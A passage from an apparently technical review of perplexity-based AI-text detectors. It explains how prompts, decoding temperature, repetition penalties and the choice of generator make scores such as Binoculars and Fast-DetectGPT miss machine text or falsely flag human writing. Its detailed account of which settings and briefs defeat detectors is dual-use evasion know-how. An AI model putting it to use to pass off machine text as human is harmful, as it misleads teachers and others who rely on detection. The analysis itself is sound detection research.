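With an outline, the machine-written film synopsis had higher perplexity than the human one in 66% of pairs, up from about half without an outline. With an outline and revision, the share rose to 84%. For news, the shares were 70% and 88%. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing would mistake the human text for the machine one in most of these pairs. For academic introductions, however, the machine text still had lower perplexity in 91% of pairs with an outline, about the same as without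 one, and in 81% with an outline and revision.

Tian and colleagues didn't test why revision has this effect. A likely reason is that it replaces vague descriptions with more specific words, which are harder to predict. The detector also lacks the outline, which would have made some of those words easier to predict. An academic introduction follows stricter conventions than a film plot, so both effects should be smaller there.

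Adding one sentence to a prompt can change the vocabulary of a whole essay. In *How You Prompt Matters!*, Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write student essays from a plain instruction and from eleven versions that each added one requirement, such as logical organisation, correct grammar or "a professional-level vocabulary". None of the requirements aimed to avoid detection. The requirements for professional vocabulary and for varied words and sentences had the largest effects. One plain GPT-4 essay on school sports starts with "Education and sports are two integral parts of a student's life". With the vocabulary requirement, it starts with "Educational institutions universally grapple with the conundrum" and contains more rare words.

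Koike and colleagues found that the content of a request affects detection more than its wording, though they tested two trained classifiers and a version of ChatGPT prompted with examples, and didn't measure perplexity. For GPT-4 essays and one of the classifiers, the standard deviation of the F1 score (out of 100) was 14.4 across the twelve instructions. It was 2.4 when they only reworded the plain instruction, and 1.1 when they repeatedly sampled essays from it. The largest drop in F1 from adding a requirement was 40.3 points. The requirements had almost no effect for an older base model, which followed them only 49% of the time, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Models that follow instructions more closely should therefore produce a wider range of texts, and probably a wider range of perplexities.

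Asking for a persona may raise perplexity further. When Hans and colleagues asked a Llama 2 chat model to write about dog training like a pirate, it produced "Arrrr, me hearties!", and a similar prompt could produce pages of dialect spelling. They published no perplexities for these texts, but misspelt words usually split into several unlikely tokens.

### Plain instructions and newer models

Many instructions have little effect on perplexity. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, continue the same human openings with and without an instruction, such as to continue the text for about 150 words. They scored the continuations with a small Qwen3.5 model that saw neither the opening nor the instruction.

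The instruction left average surprisal largely unchanged on the XSum news articles, and the paper reports the same pattern for other collections except WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas and stories, where surprisal rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the hidden prompt, which "induces more diverse stories". Asking a model to continue a news story for 150 words adds little information about which words will follow, whereas asking for a story changes what the model writes. The opening was hidden in both conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of adding an instruction, not the full prompt gap.

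The task also affected how well perplexity separated machine from human text. Wang and colleagues gave instructions to five recent chat models and matched the lengths of the human and machine texts. The average AUROC of log-likelihood was 0.90 for answers to everyday questions, between 0.75 and 0.80 for stories, news and encyclopaedia articles, and 0.60 for answers to biomedical questions. The biomedical answers were about 33 tokens long, compared with about 175 for the everyday ones. Missing prompts can have a larger effect per token in such short texts, and averages over so few tokens are noisy. The technical subject may matter too, and this comparison can't separate the three explanations.

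The scoring model can make as much difference as the task. For OLMo's texts across all seven collections, the AUROC was 0.81 with Qwen3.5-9B as the scoring model but 0.53 with the much older Falcon-7B. Tang and colleagues also used Falcon-7B, without prompts, on three recent benchmarks and got AUROCs of 0.43, 0.56 and 0.76. On the first benchmark, text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was almost always more surprising to Falcon-7B than human text, with an AUROC of 0.03, while text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.78. Each generator answered about 250 prompts from that benchmark, so different kinds of requests are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Poor results on one benchmark can therefore reflect the generator or an outdated scoring model as well as the prompts.

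## How a threshold set on one sample misclassifies another

A change in prompts, decoding settings or generator can make a perplexity detector fail in two ways. In the first, machine texts still have lower perplexity than human texts, but the threshold no longer falls between the two groups. A new threshold would fix this. In the second, the two groups overlap heavily or machine texts have higher perplexity than human texts, so no threshold makes the detector accurate.

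AUROC helps to show whether the threshold is the only problem. It stays high if so, and falls towards 0.5 or below if AI-written text no longer tends to have lower perplexity than human text. Many real cases involve both problems.

### An example with normal distributions

This example assumes that the log-perplexities of human texts, and of machine texts at each temperature, follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.4. The means are the logarithms of the average perplexities that Dubois and colleagues measured: 2.66 for human text, 1.41 for machine text at T = 0.7 and 2.40 for machine text at T = 0.9. The standard deviation is invented, so the percentages below illustrate how the errors arise and don't predict a real detector's error rates.

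The share of a group that falls below a threshold t is

share below t = Φ((t − mean) / 0.4)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

A developer who calibrates with machine texts generated at T = 0.7 might put the threshold at 2.035, halfway between the machine mean of 1.41 and the human mean of 2.66. The threshold is then 1.56 standard deviations from each mean, so the detector wrongly flags 6% of human texts and catches 94% of machine texts. If users then switch to T = 0.9, the average machine text lies above the threshold, and the detector catches only 18% of machine texts.

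A developer who calibrates with T = 0.9 texts would put the midpoint at 2.53 instead. The table also includes a threshold set on human texts alone, which allows 5% false positives.

| Texts used to set the threshold | Threshold | Human texts flagged | T = 0.7 texts caught | T = 0.9 texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and T = 0.7 | 2.035 | 6% | 94% | 18% |
| Human and T = 0.9 | 2.53 | 37% | 99.7% | 63% |
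| Human only | 2.00 | 5% | 93% | 16% |

If users generate text at T = 0.7, the threshold of 2.53 is too high. The AUROC for these texts is 0.99, and lowering the threshold to 2.035 would cut false positives from 37% to 6% while still catching 94% of the machine texts.

At T = 0.9, moving the threshold helps much less. The AUROC is only 0.68 because the two distributions largely overlap. Raising the threshold from 2.035 to 2.53 catches 63% of these texts instead of 18%, but it also flags six times as many human texts.

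At T = 1.0, the ranking reverses, and machine texts tend to have higher perplexity than human texts. Dubois and colleagues' average perplexity of 38.08 gives a mean log-perplexity of 3.64, well above the human mean, and the AUROC drops to 0.04. A threshold high enough to catch half of the machine texts would also flag 99% of human texts. A few extreme texts may have inflated the average, but the ranking reverses whenever the machine mean is above the human mean.

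A detector with two thresholds could flag texts with unusually low or unusually high perplexity. If 2.5% of human texts lay beyond each threshold, the detector would catch 88% of texts generated at temperature 0.7 and 69% of texts generated at temperature 1.0. It would still catch only 10% of texts generated at temperature 0.9, because their perplexities are close to those of human texts.

### Misses and false accusations

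The false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts that the detector flags, depends only on the threshold and the human texts. Once a developer has fixed the threshold, changes in how people use language models can't affect that rate. If the developer set the threshold using only human texts, a new prompt or temperature causes the detector to miss AI-written texts but adds no false positives.

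If the threshold was set using machine texts, their decoding settings also affect how many human texts the detector misclassifies. In the example, calibrating with texts generated at T = 0.9 instead of T = 0.7 raises the false-positive rate from 6% to 37%, although the human texts are the same. A developer who adds missed machine texts to the calibration sample and recalculates the best threshold may cause the same increase.

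When a detector misses more machine-written essays, each flag also becomes less reliable. Suppose a teacher uses the 2.035 threshold to check 100 essays, 20 of them machine-written. With a false-positive rate of 6%, the detector flags about five of the 80 human essays, however the machine essays were generated. If the machine essays were generated at T = 0.7, it also flags about 19 of them, so roughly one flagged essay in five is human. If they were generated at T = 0.9, it flags only about four of them, and more than half of the flagged essays are human.

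A change in the human writing, by contrast, raises or lowers the false-positive rate however the developer set the threshold. Suppose the human-only threshold of 2.00 (in log perplexity) was set on texts with a typical perplexity of about 14. If the detector then checks more formulaic human writing, with a typical perplexity of about 11, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 15%. If the writing is instead less predictable by the same margin on the log scale, the rate falls to about 1%. Conformal thresholds, which use a human calibration sample to set a formal limit on false positives, also rely on new human texts resembling that sample.

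### The same task with different decoding settings

Experiments on a fixed task confirm that decoding settings alone can change how well perplexity ranks texts. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2026) had several models continue the first 30 tokens of human texts, changing one decoding setting at a time. They trimmed each human and machine pair to the same length and scored both texts with GPT-2 Large. The table gives the AUROC of average log-likelihood.

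| Setting changed | OPT-2.7B, news | Gemma-7B, news | GPT-5-chat, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (T = 1.0; top-k 50 for OPT and Gemma) | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Top-k 40 | 0.68 | 0.56 | not available |
| Top-p 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

For OPT-2.7B, an older open-weight model, the AUROC on the same task ranges from 0.68 to 0.94 depending on the decoding settings. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spreads, a threshold that allowed 5% false positives would catch about 17% of the texts generated with the default settings, 31% with top-p at 0.96 and 69% at T = 0.7. These percentages are rough conversions from the AUROCs, but they show that the detection rate at one setting is a poor predictor of the rate at another.

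The open models kept their default top-k of 50 when Chen and Khisti changed top-p, so the top-p row is not a clean comparison of top-p with top-k sampling. Top-p removed further tokens from the 50 that top-k had kept. It has the most effect where a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. At those positions, top-k sampling keeps dozens of unlikely tokens whether k is 50 or 40, which may be why reducing k made almost no difference.

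*DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) found the same order with four older models, this time scoring each text with the model that wrote it. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of log-likelihood averaged 0.73 with plain sampling at T = 1, 0.76 with top-k at 40 and 0.82 with top-p at 0.96. On stories, the averages were 0.92, 0.94 and 0.97. Decoding settings matter less for the stories because perplexity already separates machine-written stories from human ones well with plain sampling.

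The settings also had less effect on GPT-5-chat. Its AUROCs ranged only from 0.57 to 0.67, and the default result varied by about 0.03 between random test sets. This fits the expectation that chat models are less sensitive to decoding settings, although the chat model wrote stories and the other two wrote news. But perplexity was poor at separating its texts from human writing at every setting, so a detector would gain little from this stability.

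RAID, the benchmark from which Dubois and colleagues took their prompts, had already tested changes in decoding on a much larger scale in 2024. According to the literature review in Kirichenko's *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), RAID contains six million machine texts from eleven models, and detectors' performance collapsed when the decoding strategy changed.

### Generators that reverse the ranking

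Changing the generator can have an even larger effect than changing the settings. The contrast between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case of a wider pattern in GEN, one of the three benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used. The table shows results for average log-likelihood, scored with Falcon-7B. For the last column, they reset the threshold for each generator to allow at most 5% false positives.

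| Generator | AUROC | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.64 | 24.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.03 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 19.6% |

For five of the eight generators, the AUROC is below 0.5 and the detector catches at most 2% of their texts. A detector that flags close to 5% of human texts would therefore flag human texts at a higher rate than texts from these models. Reversing the rule, so that high perplexity indicates machine writing, would raise the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.97 but lower it for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.22. Since a detector's users don't know which model wrote a text, they can't know which rule to apply.

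In each of the four families, the larger model's texts were easier to detect. Perhaps larger models write text that is more predictable to Falcon-7B, but the Llama models also come from different versions, and four pairs are too few to establish a rule. The pooled AUROC for all eight generators is 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, but pooling obscures that the detector ranks human and AI texts in opposite orders for different generators.

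Ranking can fail even when the same model generates and scores the text. When Su and colleagues used each model to score the Wikipedia paragraphs it had generated at T = 1, the AUROC was 0.91 for GPT-2 XL, 0.81 for OPT-13B, 0.69 for GPT-NeoX-20B and 0.43 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. LLaMA has about as many parameters as OPT-13B, so size alone can't explain the difference between them. The result is consistent with Cao and colleagues' argument about calibrated base models sampled at T = 1.

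Token surprisal is distributed almost identically in human news articles and those written by GPT-5-chat. Chen and Khisti compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from human articles was 0.0018 for the older GPT-J-6B and 0.00006 for GPT-5-chat, about a thirtieth as much. The AUROC of log-likelihood for the GPT-5-chat articles was 0.43. Moving the threshold would not separate these articles from human ones any better, though using a newer scoring model than GPT-2 Large might.

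Their paper also tests Lastde++ at the threshold of 2 that its developers recommend for every generator. Lastde++ combines the likelihood of a text with a measure of how its token probabilities vary.

| Machine texts | AUROC of Lastde++ | F1 at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by Llama-2-13B | 0.99 | 95.6 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs by Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 80.9 |
| News by GPT-J-6B | 0.85 | 63.4 |
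| Stories by GPT-5-chat | 0.31 | 0 |

An F1 of 0 means that the detector caught none of the GPT-5-chat stories. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this, because the scores ranked human and AI text in reverse order. For the GPT-J-6B news articles, the problem was probably the threshold. If the scores for human and AI text were normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.85 would allow an F1 of about 77 with the threshold midway between the two means, well above the 63.4 that the fixed threshold achieved.

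### Moving a threshold to another benchmark

In the most direct test of whether thresholds transfer, Tang and colleagues set one threshold for each of eight detectors and applied it unchanged to three benchmarks. They chose the threshold that caught the most machine texts while flagging at most 5% of 2,000 human texts from GEN. Raising a perplexity threshold never reduces the number of machine texts it catches, so the human texts in effect determine the threshold, which is set as high as the 5% limit allows.

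On DetectRL-X, another of the benchmarks, the resulting false-positive rates ranged from 3.87% for plain log-likelihood to 30.20% for Binoculars, the normalised score of Hans and colleagues. Five of the eight detectors flagged more than 22% of the human texts. Because the false-positive rate is calculated only from human texts, these increases must come from differences in the human writing, not from the generators or their decoding settings. GEN contains scientific papers, Reddit posts, stories, how-to guides and Wikipedia articles, whereas DetectRL-X also includes news, novels and web copy written to rank well in search engines.

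The table compares the two detectors at the ends of that range. The last column gives the share of machine texts each would catch with its threshold reset on the test texts to allow at most 5% false positives.

| Detector and test texts | AUROC | Human texts flagged, GEN threshold | Machine texts caught, GEN threshold | Machine texts caught, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, new GEN texts | 0.43 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
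| Log-likelihood, DetectRL-X | 0.56 | 3.9% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Log-likelihood, HART | 0.76 | 6.0% | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| Binoculars, new GEN texts | 0.46 | 3.8% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Binoculars, DetectRL-X | 0.68 | 30.2% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
| Binoculars, HART | 0.91 | 6.6% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

The log-likelihood threshold corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4 under Falcon-7B. It kept false positives between 3.9% and 6.0% on all three benchmarks, so by that standard it transferred well. But it caught fewer than a quarter of the machine texts on each benchmark, and resetting it hardly helps, mainly because log-likelihood does a poor job of ranking machine texts apart from human ones.

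On DetectRL-X, Binoculars with the GEN threshold catches 57% of machine texts but also flags 30% of human texts. Resetting the threshold lowers the false positive rate to 5%, but Binoculars then catches only 9% of machine texts. On HART, which consists of essays, scientific papers, creative writing and news, the GEN threshold works almost as well as one chosen for those texts. A threshold that works on one new benchmark may therefore fail on another.

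A change of language can also raise false positives. Tang and colleagues' detector flagged 7% of the English human-written texts in DetectRL-X at its GEN threshold, but 12% of the Spanish ones.

### Changing the brief or the source

Benchmarks usually change several things at once, which makes the effect of the prompt hard to isolate. Kirichenko held the model and the task fixed and changed only the brief. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote Russian articles for 45 tasks. For each task, every model received a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief and a brief that asked it to avoid typical features of machine writing. An open Russian language model then scored the articles.

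Asking the models to avoid typical machine features raised average surprisal by 0.114 per token compared with the neutral brief (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.131). The strict editorial brief raised it by only 0.013, with an interval that included zero, so detailed instructions don't necessarily change perplexity much.

An increase of 0.114 raises perplexity by 12%. Kirichenko didn't apply a threshold to these scores, but the normal-distribution example illustrates the possible effect. With the threshold at 2.035, the same increase would reduce the share of texts caught from 94% to 90% at T = 0.7 and from 18% to 12% at T = 0.9. The loss depends on both the size of the shift and how many texts lie close to the threshold.

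Spelling can have a similar effect. When Kirichenko added spelling errors to 60 human and machine documents, average surprisal changed by a median of 0.12. Careful proofreading could therefore move a human text about as far towards a detector's threshold, even though it has nothing to do with who wrote the text.

The study also includes a clear example of a misplaced threshold. As a check on the data, Kirichenko trained a classifier using only the source of each text, not its wording. On texts from new sources, its median AUROC was 1.0, but its median false-positive rate at the usual threshold of 0.5 was 100%. In a typical test, every human text scored above 0.5 and was misclassified as machine-written, while every machine text scored higher still. The perfect AUROC reflects how the human and machine texts were collected, since the classifier had no information about their style.

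A more realistic classifier, trained on 22 features of style, had a median false-positive rate of 3.8% across different tests. When the training data left out search-optimised web copy, the rate rose to 31% overall and 52% for academic papers, although the AUROC was still 0.94. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have prevented most of these errors, but the classifier would then have caught only 63% of the machine texts, compared with a median of 98% across the tests.

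## Scores that subtract or divide by expected perplexity

Moving a threshold can't fix a score that ranks machine and human texts in the wrong order. Normalised scores are meant to correct the ranking by comparing a text's surprisal with the surprisal expected under a language model in the same context, so that an unusual subject alone doesn't make a text look human.

### Observed and expected surprisal

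A detector computes a normalised score in four steps.

1. It runs a scoring model over the text and keeps the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position.
2. It looks up the surprisal of the token that appears there, which is the observed surprisal.
3. It multiplies every possible token's surprisal by that token's probability and adds up the results. The total is the expected surprisal, which equals the entropy if one model supplies all the probabilities.
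4. It adds up the observed and expected surprisals over the whole text, then divides one total by the other or subtracts.

Binoculars, the score that Hans and colleagues proposed, divides. It uses two related models that share a vocabulary. One model, q, measures surprisal, and the other, r, says how often to expect each token:

expected surprisal at a position = −(sum over tokens of r(token) × ln q(token))

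Binoculars score = (sum of observed surprisals) / (sum of expected surprisals)

Dividing both sums by the number of tokens gives the log-perplexity in the numerator and what Hans and colleagues call the log cross-perplexity in the denominator. In their default version, q is Falcon-7B-Instruct and r is Falcon-7B, the base model it came from. Human texts score about 1 on average, and the detector labels a text machine-written if it scores below 0.901.

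The table shows four of their examples. The expected surprisal for the capybara passage follows from its other two numbers.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Expected surprisal | Binoculars score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's capybara passage | 2.20 | 3.01 | 0.73 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You", an unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |
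| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |

Perplexity alone would rank the AI-written capybara passage as more human than "Blowin' in the Wind", which is so famous that a language model can easily predict it. Binoculars classifies both correctly. The capybara passage has high perplexity, but the expected perplexity in such a context is even higher.

Normalising doesn't fully solve the problem of memorised texts, such as the Constitution. Their words follow the model's top choices almost everywhere, much as they do in text generated at a low temperature. Three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the machine side of the threshold.

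### Why normalising helps with hidden prompts

The scoring model still runs without the prompt. Ideally, its probabilities are an average of those it would assign under all the prompts that could have led to the text so far, so the expected surprisal is about right for a typical prompt and too low for an unusual one.

In a long text, the error from an unusual prompt may be small. In the earlier four-word example, "capybara" had a surprisal of 10.8 without the prompt. If the expected surprisal at that position was 6 (an invented figure), the excess is 4.8. GPT-4's passage has about 125 tokens and a total expected surprisal of about 375, so an excess of that size would raise its Binoculars score by only 0.013. A prompt that contains a whole article is harder to correct for, because each new name or figure from the article can add more excess surprisal.

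Hans and colleagues also tested changes of style by asking Llama-2-13B-chat to complete a range of writing tasks in the voice of Carl Sagan, in a casual style without robotic words, or like a pirate. The pirate voice reduced Binoculars' detections the most, but only by about 1% at a fixed threshold. The scoring model gives pirate spelling a low probability at first, but a higher one after a few lines.

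On news articles written by ChatGPT, plain perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 but caught only 65% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, while Binoculars caught 95%. For student essays, plain perplexity caught 78% and Binoculars caught 98%.

Results for GPT-4 were less consistent. Binoculars detected 90% of the GPT-4 answers in Open Orca, a public collection of prompts and model answers. When Hans and colleagues generated new answers to prompts from that collection with the March 2024 version of GPT-4, it detected only 54 of 129 (42%), compared with 125 of 129 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Because both sets of GPT-4 answers used prompts from the same source, the likely causes of the drop are a change in GPT-4 or different generation settings.

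### Fast-DetectGPT counts standard deviations

Fast-DetectGPT, another normalised score from 2024, subtracts instead of dividing:

Fast-DetectGPT score = (sum of expected surprisals − sum of observed surprisals) / √(sum of the variances of surprisal)

Each variance measures how much surprisal would vary at that position if the model r generated the token. A high score means that the text is less surprising than expected, which suggests that a machine wrote it. According to *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), scores for text generated by r should have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

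Unlike the Binoculars ratio, this score depends on length. If tokens are less surprising than expected by the same average amount in short and long texts, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the denominator grows only with the square root of that number. A text four times as long therefore scores twice as high.

The same paper notes that a temperature applied to the scoring model cancels out of the formula, because it changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The generator's temperature doesn't cancel out, because it affects which tokens end up in the text. The paper's mathematical argument for why machine text scores high takes the generator's temperature to zero, and the paper relies on experiments for ordinary temperatures.

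### Decoding settings remain in the score

Normalised scores still depend on the generator's temperature, as the earlier three-token example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 shows. Its entropy is 0.90, and the detector uses this as the expected surprisal whatever temperature the generator used. The last column gives the average Fast-DetectGPT score for a text of 100 such tokens, with one model in both roles.

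| Generator's temperature | Observed surprisal | Observed / expected | Fast-DetectGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.21 | −3.4 |

If the context is more open, so that each token combines two independent choices of this kind, there are nine possible tokens and the entropy doubles to 1.80. At T = 0.5 the observed surprisal also doubles, to 1.37. The perplexity rises from 1.98 to 3.94, but the ratio of surprisal to entropy is still 0.76. Dividing by the entropy therefore removes the effect of the more open context but not the effect of temperature.

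The cancellation is exact only in a simple example like this one. But whenever the scoring model is also the generator, the average observed surprisal rises with the generator's temperature and equals the entropy at T = 1, so in any context the ratio is below 1 at lower temperatures and above 1 at higher ones.

A normalised score thus roughly measures a text's temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) explicitly estimates this temperature from a model's probabilities for any text, including human writing. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the temperature at which the model's expected total surprisal equals the observed total, so a ratio above 1 corresponds to an estimate above 1.

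Human text also has a ratio of about 1. Normalised scores can separate it from machine text only because most machine text has lower perplexity than expected under the scoring model, as if it had been sampled at a lower temperature. Text from chat models can show this pattern even at T = 1, but text from a base model sampled at T = 1 does not.

### Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT across decoding settings

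Dubois and colleagues tested both scores on the texts whose perplexities they had measured. They measured surprisal with Llama-3.2-3B, which had written the texts, and used its Instruct version to supply the expected draws, a setup close to the best case for both detectors.

| Setting | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
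| Temperature 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Top-k 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Top-k 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

When the sampling temperature rises from 0.9 to 1.1, Binoculars goes from ranking 94% of pairs of human and machine texts correctly to ranking 98% of them incorrectly. If the score measures sampling temperature, this reversal is expected, because the ratio for machine text rises past the human value of about 1.

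A repetition penalty has a similar effect. Suppose "the" has already appeared in the text and has a probability of 0.9, while ten unused words have 0.01 each. The expected surprisal is 0.56 nats. A penalty that cuts the odds of "the" by a factor of 2.6 lowers its probability to 0.78, and the observed surprisal averages 1.11 nats, twice the expected value. Normalising can't correct this, because the detector calculates expected surprisal from the probabilities before the penalty.

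Dubois and colleagues looked for the cause by correlating AUROC with various measurements across the settings. Entropy was the best predictor, with correlations of −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT, followed by the divergence between the two scoring models, at −0.85 and −0.90. They conclude that the detectors treat divergence between the two models as a sign of human writing, and that unusual decoding settings produce text on which the models diverge.

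This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Binoculars formula. The denominator, expected surprisal, equals the entropy of r plus the divergence of r from q. More disagreement therefore raises the denominator and lowers the score, which makes a text look *more* machine-like. Odd text probably raises both disagreement and entropy, but the direct cause of the reversal is that observed surprisal rises faster than expected surprisal.

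Perplexity predicts failure almost as well as entropy does, with a rank correlation of −0.94 for both detectors. The ordinary correlations are weaker, at −0.46 and −0.61, because a few enormous perplexities distort them. The paper presents the weaker correlations as a sign that normalising works as Hans and colleagues intended, but the settings that raise perplexity most are still the ones that defeat the normalised scores.

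At a repetition penalty of 1.05, Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human and machine texts overlap almost completely, whereas Binoculars separates them well but in the wrong order. Dubois and colleagues suspect the difference arises because they estimated Fast-DetectGPT's expected surprisal from random samples, which can miss rare words. Tang and colleagues computed it exactly, and their two-model versions of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with that explanation, but they didn't test high temperatures or repetition penalties.

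### A second threshold and an averaged scoring model

Because Binoculars reverses so cleanly, Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold that flags very high scores. They didn't test it, but the table uses their AUROCs to estimate roughly how well it would work, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spreads for human and AI text. The estimates allow 5% false positives in total, which the two-threshold detector splits evenly between low and high scores.

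| Setting | Caught with one threshold | Caught with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 73% | 62% |
| Top-k 1,000 | 12% | 8% |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0% | 55% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0% | 83% |

The second threshold catches many texts that a single threshold misses. However, adding it reduces detection at ordinary settings somewhat, and it doesn't help detect texts whose scores fall among human scores. Much of the gain is of little use because it comes from garbled text generated at temperatures above 1. The main practical benefit would be catching text generated with a light repetition penalty.

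An upper threshold would also bring a new kind of false accusation, because human texts full of errors, serial numbers or scanning mistakes would move towards a machine verdict. Hans and colleagues scored random sequences of tokens to check whether typing errors, codes and other random-looking strings might cause false positives. The sequences averaged about 1.35, which is safely on the human side when there is no upper threshold.

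Dubois and colleagues tested another remedy. They replaced the scoring model's probabilities with their average across all 37 decoding configurations, so that the detector would no longer assume one setting. For Binoculars, the AUROC rose from 0.992 to 0.993 at T = 0.7, from 0.02 to 0.03 at T = 1.1 and from 0.07 to 0.10 at a penalty of 1.05. The ranking remained reversed at the last two settings. Fast-DetectGPT gained about 0.02 at T = 0.7 but did slightly worse at the other two settings.

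### TempTest and NTS

If normalised scores respond to temperature anyway, a detector can look for traces of temperature directly, as *TempTest* does (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025). A generator divides the tempered probabilities at each position by their total, which varies between positions. At T = 0.8, this division raises every tempered probability by 24% in the three-token example, but by only 2% where one token has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each. *TempTest* measures the distortion that these uneven increases leave in a text.

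TempTest can be used without knowing which model wrote the text, but it requires an assumed temperature. Tang and colleagues used 0.8 throughout, as in the original experiments.

NTS, a score from 2026, measures how a text's probability changes with the scoring model's temperature. The version that Tang and colleagues ran scores the text at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.4 and takes the absolute difference between the two average log-probabilities. It then subtracts the expected value and divides by the average standard deviation.

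Without the absolute value, this would add little. For each token, the difference between the two log-probabilities is

0.71 × ln p(token) + a term that depends only on the prefix

Subtracting the expected difference removes the second term and leaves 0.71 times the deviation that Fast-DetectGPT measures. In the three-token example, the average difference is 0.14 for text generated at T = 0.5, −0.01 at T = 1 and −0.15 at T = 2. Taking the absolute value gives high scores to text generated at either unusually low or unusually high temperatures, so it works much like adding a second threshold. This could make NTS more robust to unusual decoding settings than Binoculars, but it would also carry a second threshold's risk of flagging odd human writing.

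### Uncertainty++ and the least likely tokens

Most words in a text are easy for both people and models to predict, so they reveal little about its origin. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, therefore keep only the least likely 15% of tokens in each text. Their detector, Uncertainty++, adds two quantities:

score = β × (normalised log-probability of these tokens) + (1 − β) × (average Rényi entropy at the same positions)

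The weight β lies between 0 and 1. To normalise the first part, the detector draws about 100 tokens at every position, selects the least likely 15% of each set, and compares the text with the mean and standard deviation of those results. Rényi entropy is a variant of entropy that can be adjusted to emphasise likely or unlikely tokens.

With GPT-J as the scoring model and texts from 12 generators, the average AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.92 for Lastde++, 0.86 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.71 for plain log-likelihood. On Reddit posts, selecting unlikely tokens raised the average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.96 but lowered the AUROC for GPT-4 Turbo, the only commercial chat model among the 12, from 0.95 to 0.89.

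Guo and colleagues also tested changes in decoding by having GPT-5 continue arXiv texts with different temperatures, top-p values and frequency penalties. Uncertainty++ beat Lastde++ by an average of 11.6 AUROC points and stayed fairly stable as the frequency penalty rose, while the older detectors got clearly worse. This is the most relevant test of a normalised score on a current type of model, though each dataset has only 150 human texts and the result covers one kind of writing.

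The paper credits the entropy term for this stability. It proves that if a different decoding setting makes an unlikely token even less likely, the token's log-probability can fall without limit while the Rényi entropy barely changes. The proof changes one token's probability and keeps the rest of the context the same. In real text, unlikely tokens also change the contexts that follow, and Dubois and colleagues found that entropy rose sharply under the settings that made their detectors fail.

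Partly offsetting changes in the two parts of the Uncertainty++ score may explain the result better. High entropy raises the score, so a setting that produces more surprising text lowers the first part and raises the second. The size of the effect is unclear under either explanation. Removing the entropy term lowered AUROC by only 0.9 points on the Reddit posts, and Guo and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison with altered decoding settings.

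### Context Perturbation Discrepancy

The newest of these scores, which Tang and colleagues published in November 2026, compares two contexts instead of two temperatures. A single model scores each token twice, once with all the earlier text and once with only the token immediately before it. The gain is the increase in log-probability that the longer context brings:

gain = ln p(token | all earlier text) − ln p(token | previous token only)

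The detector then subtracts the gain the model expects at that position, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Context Perturbation Discrepancy, or CPD, adds up the results and scales them:

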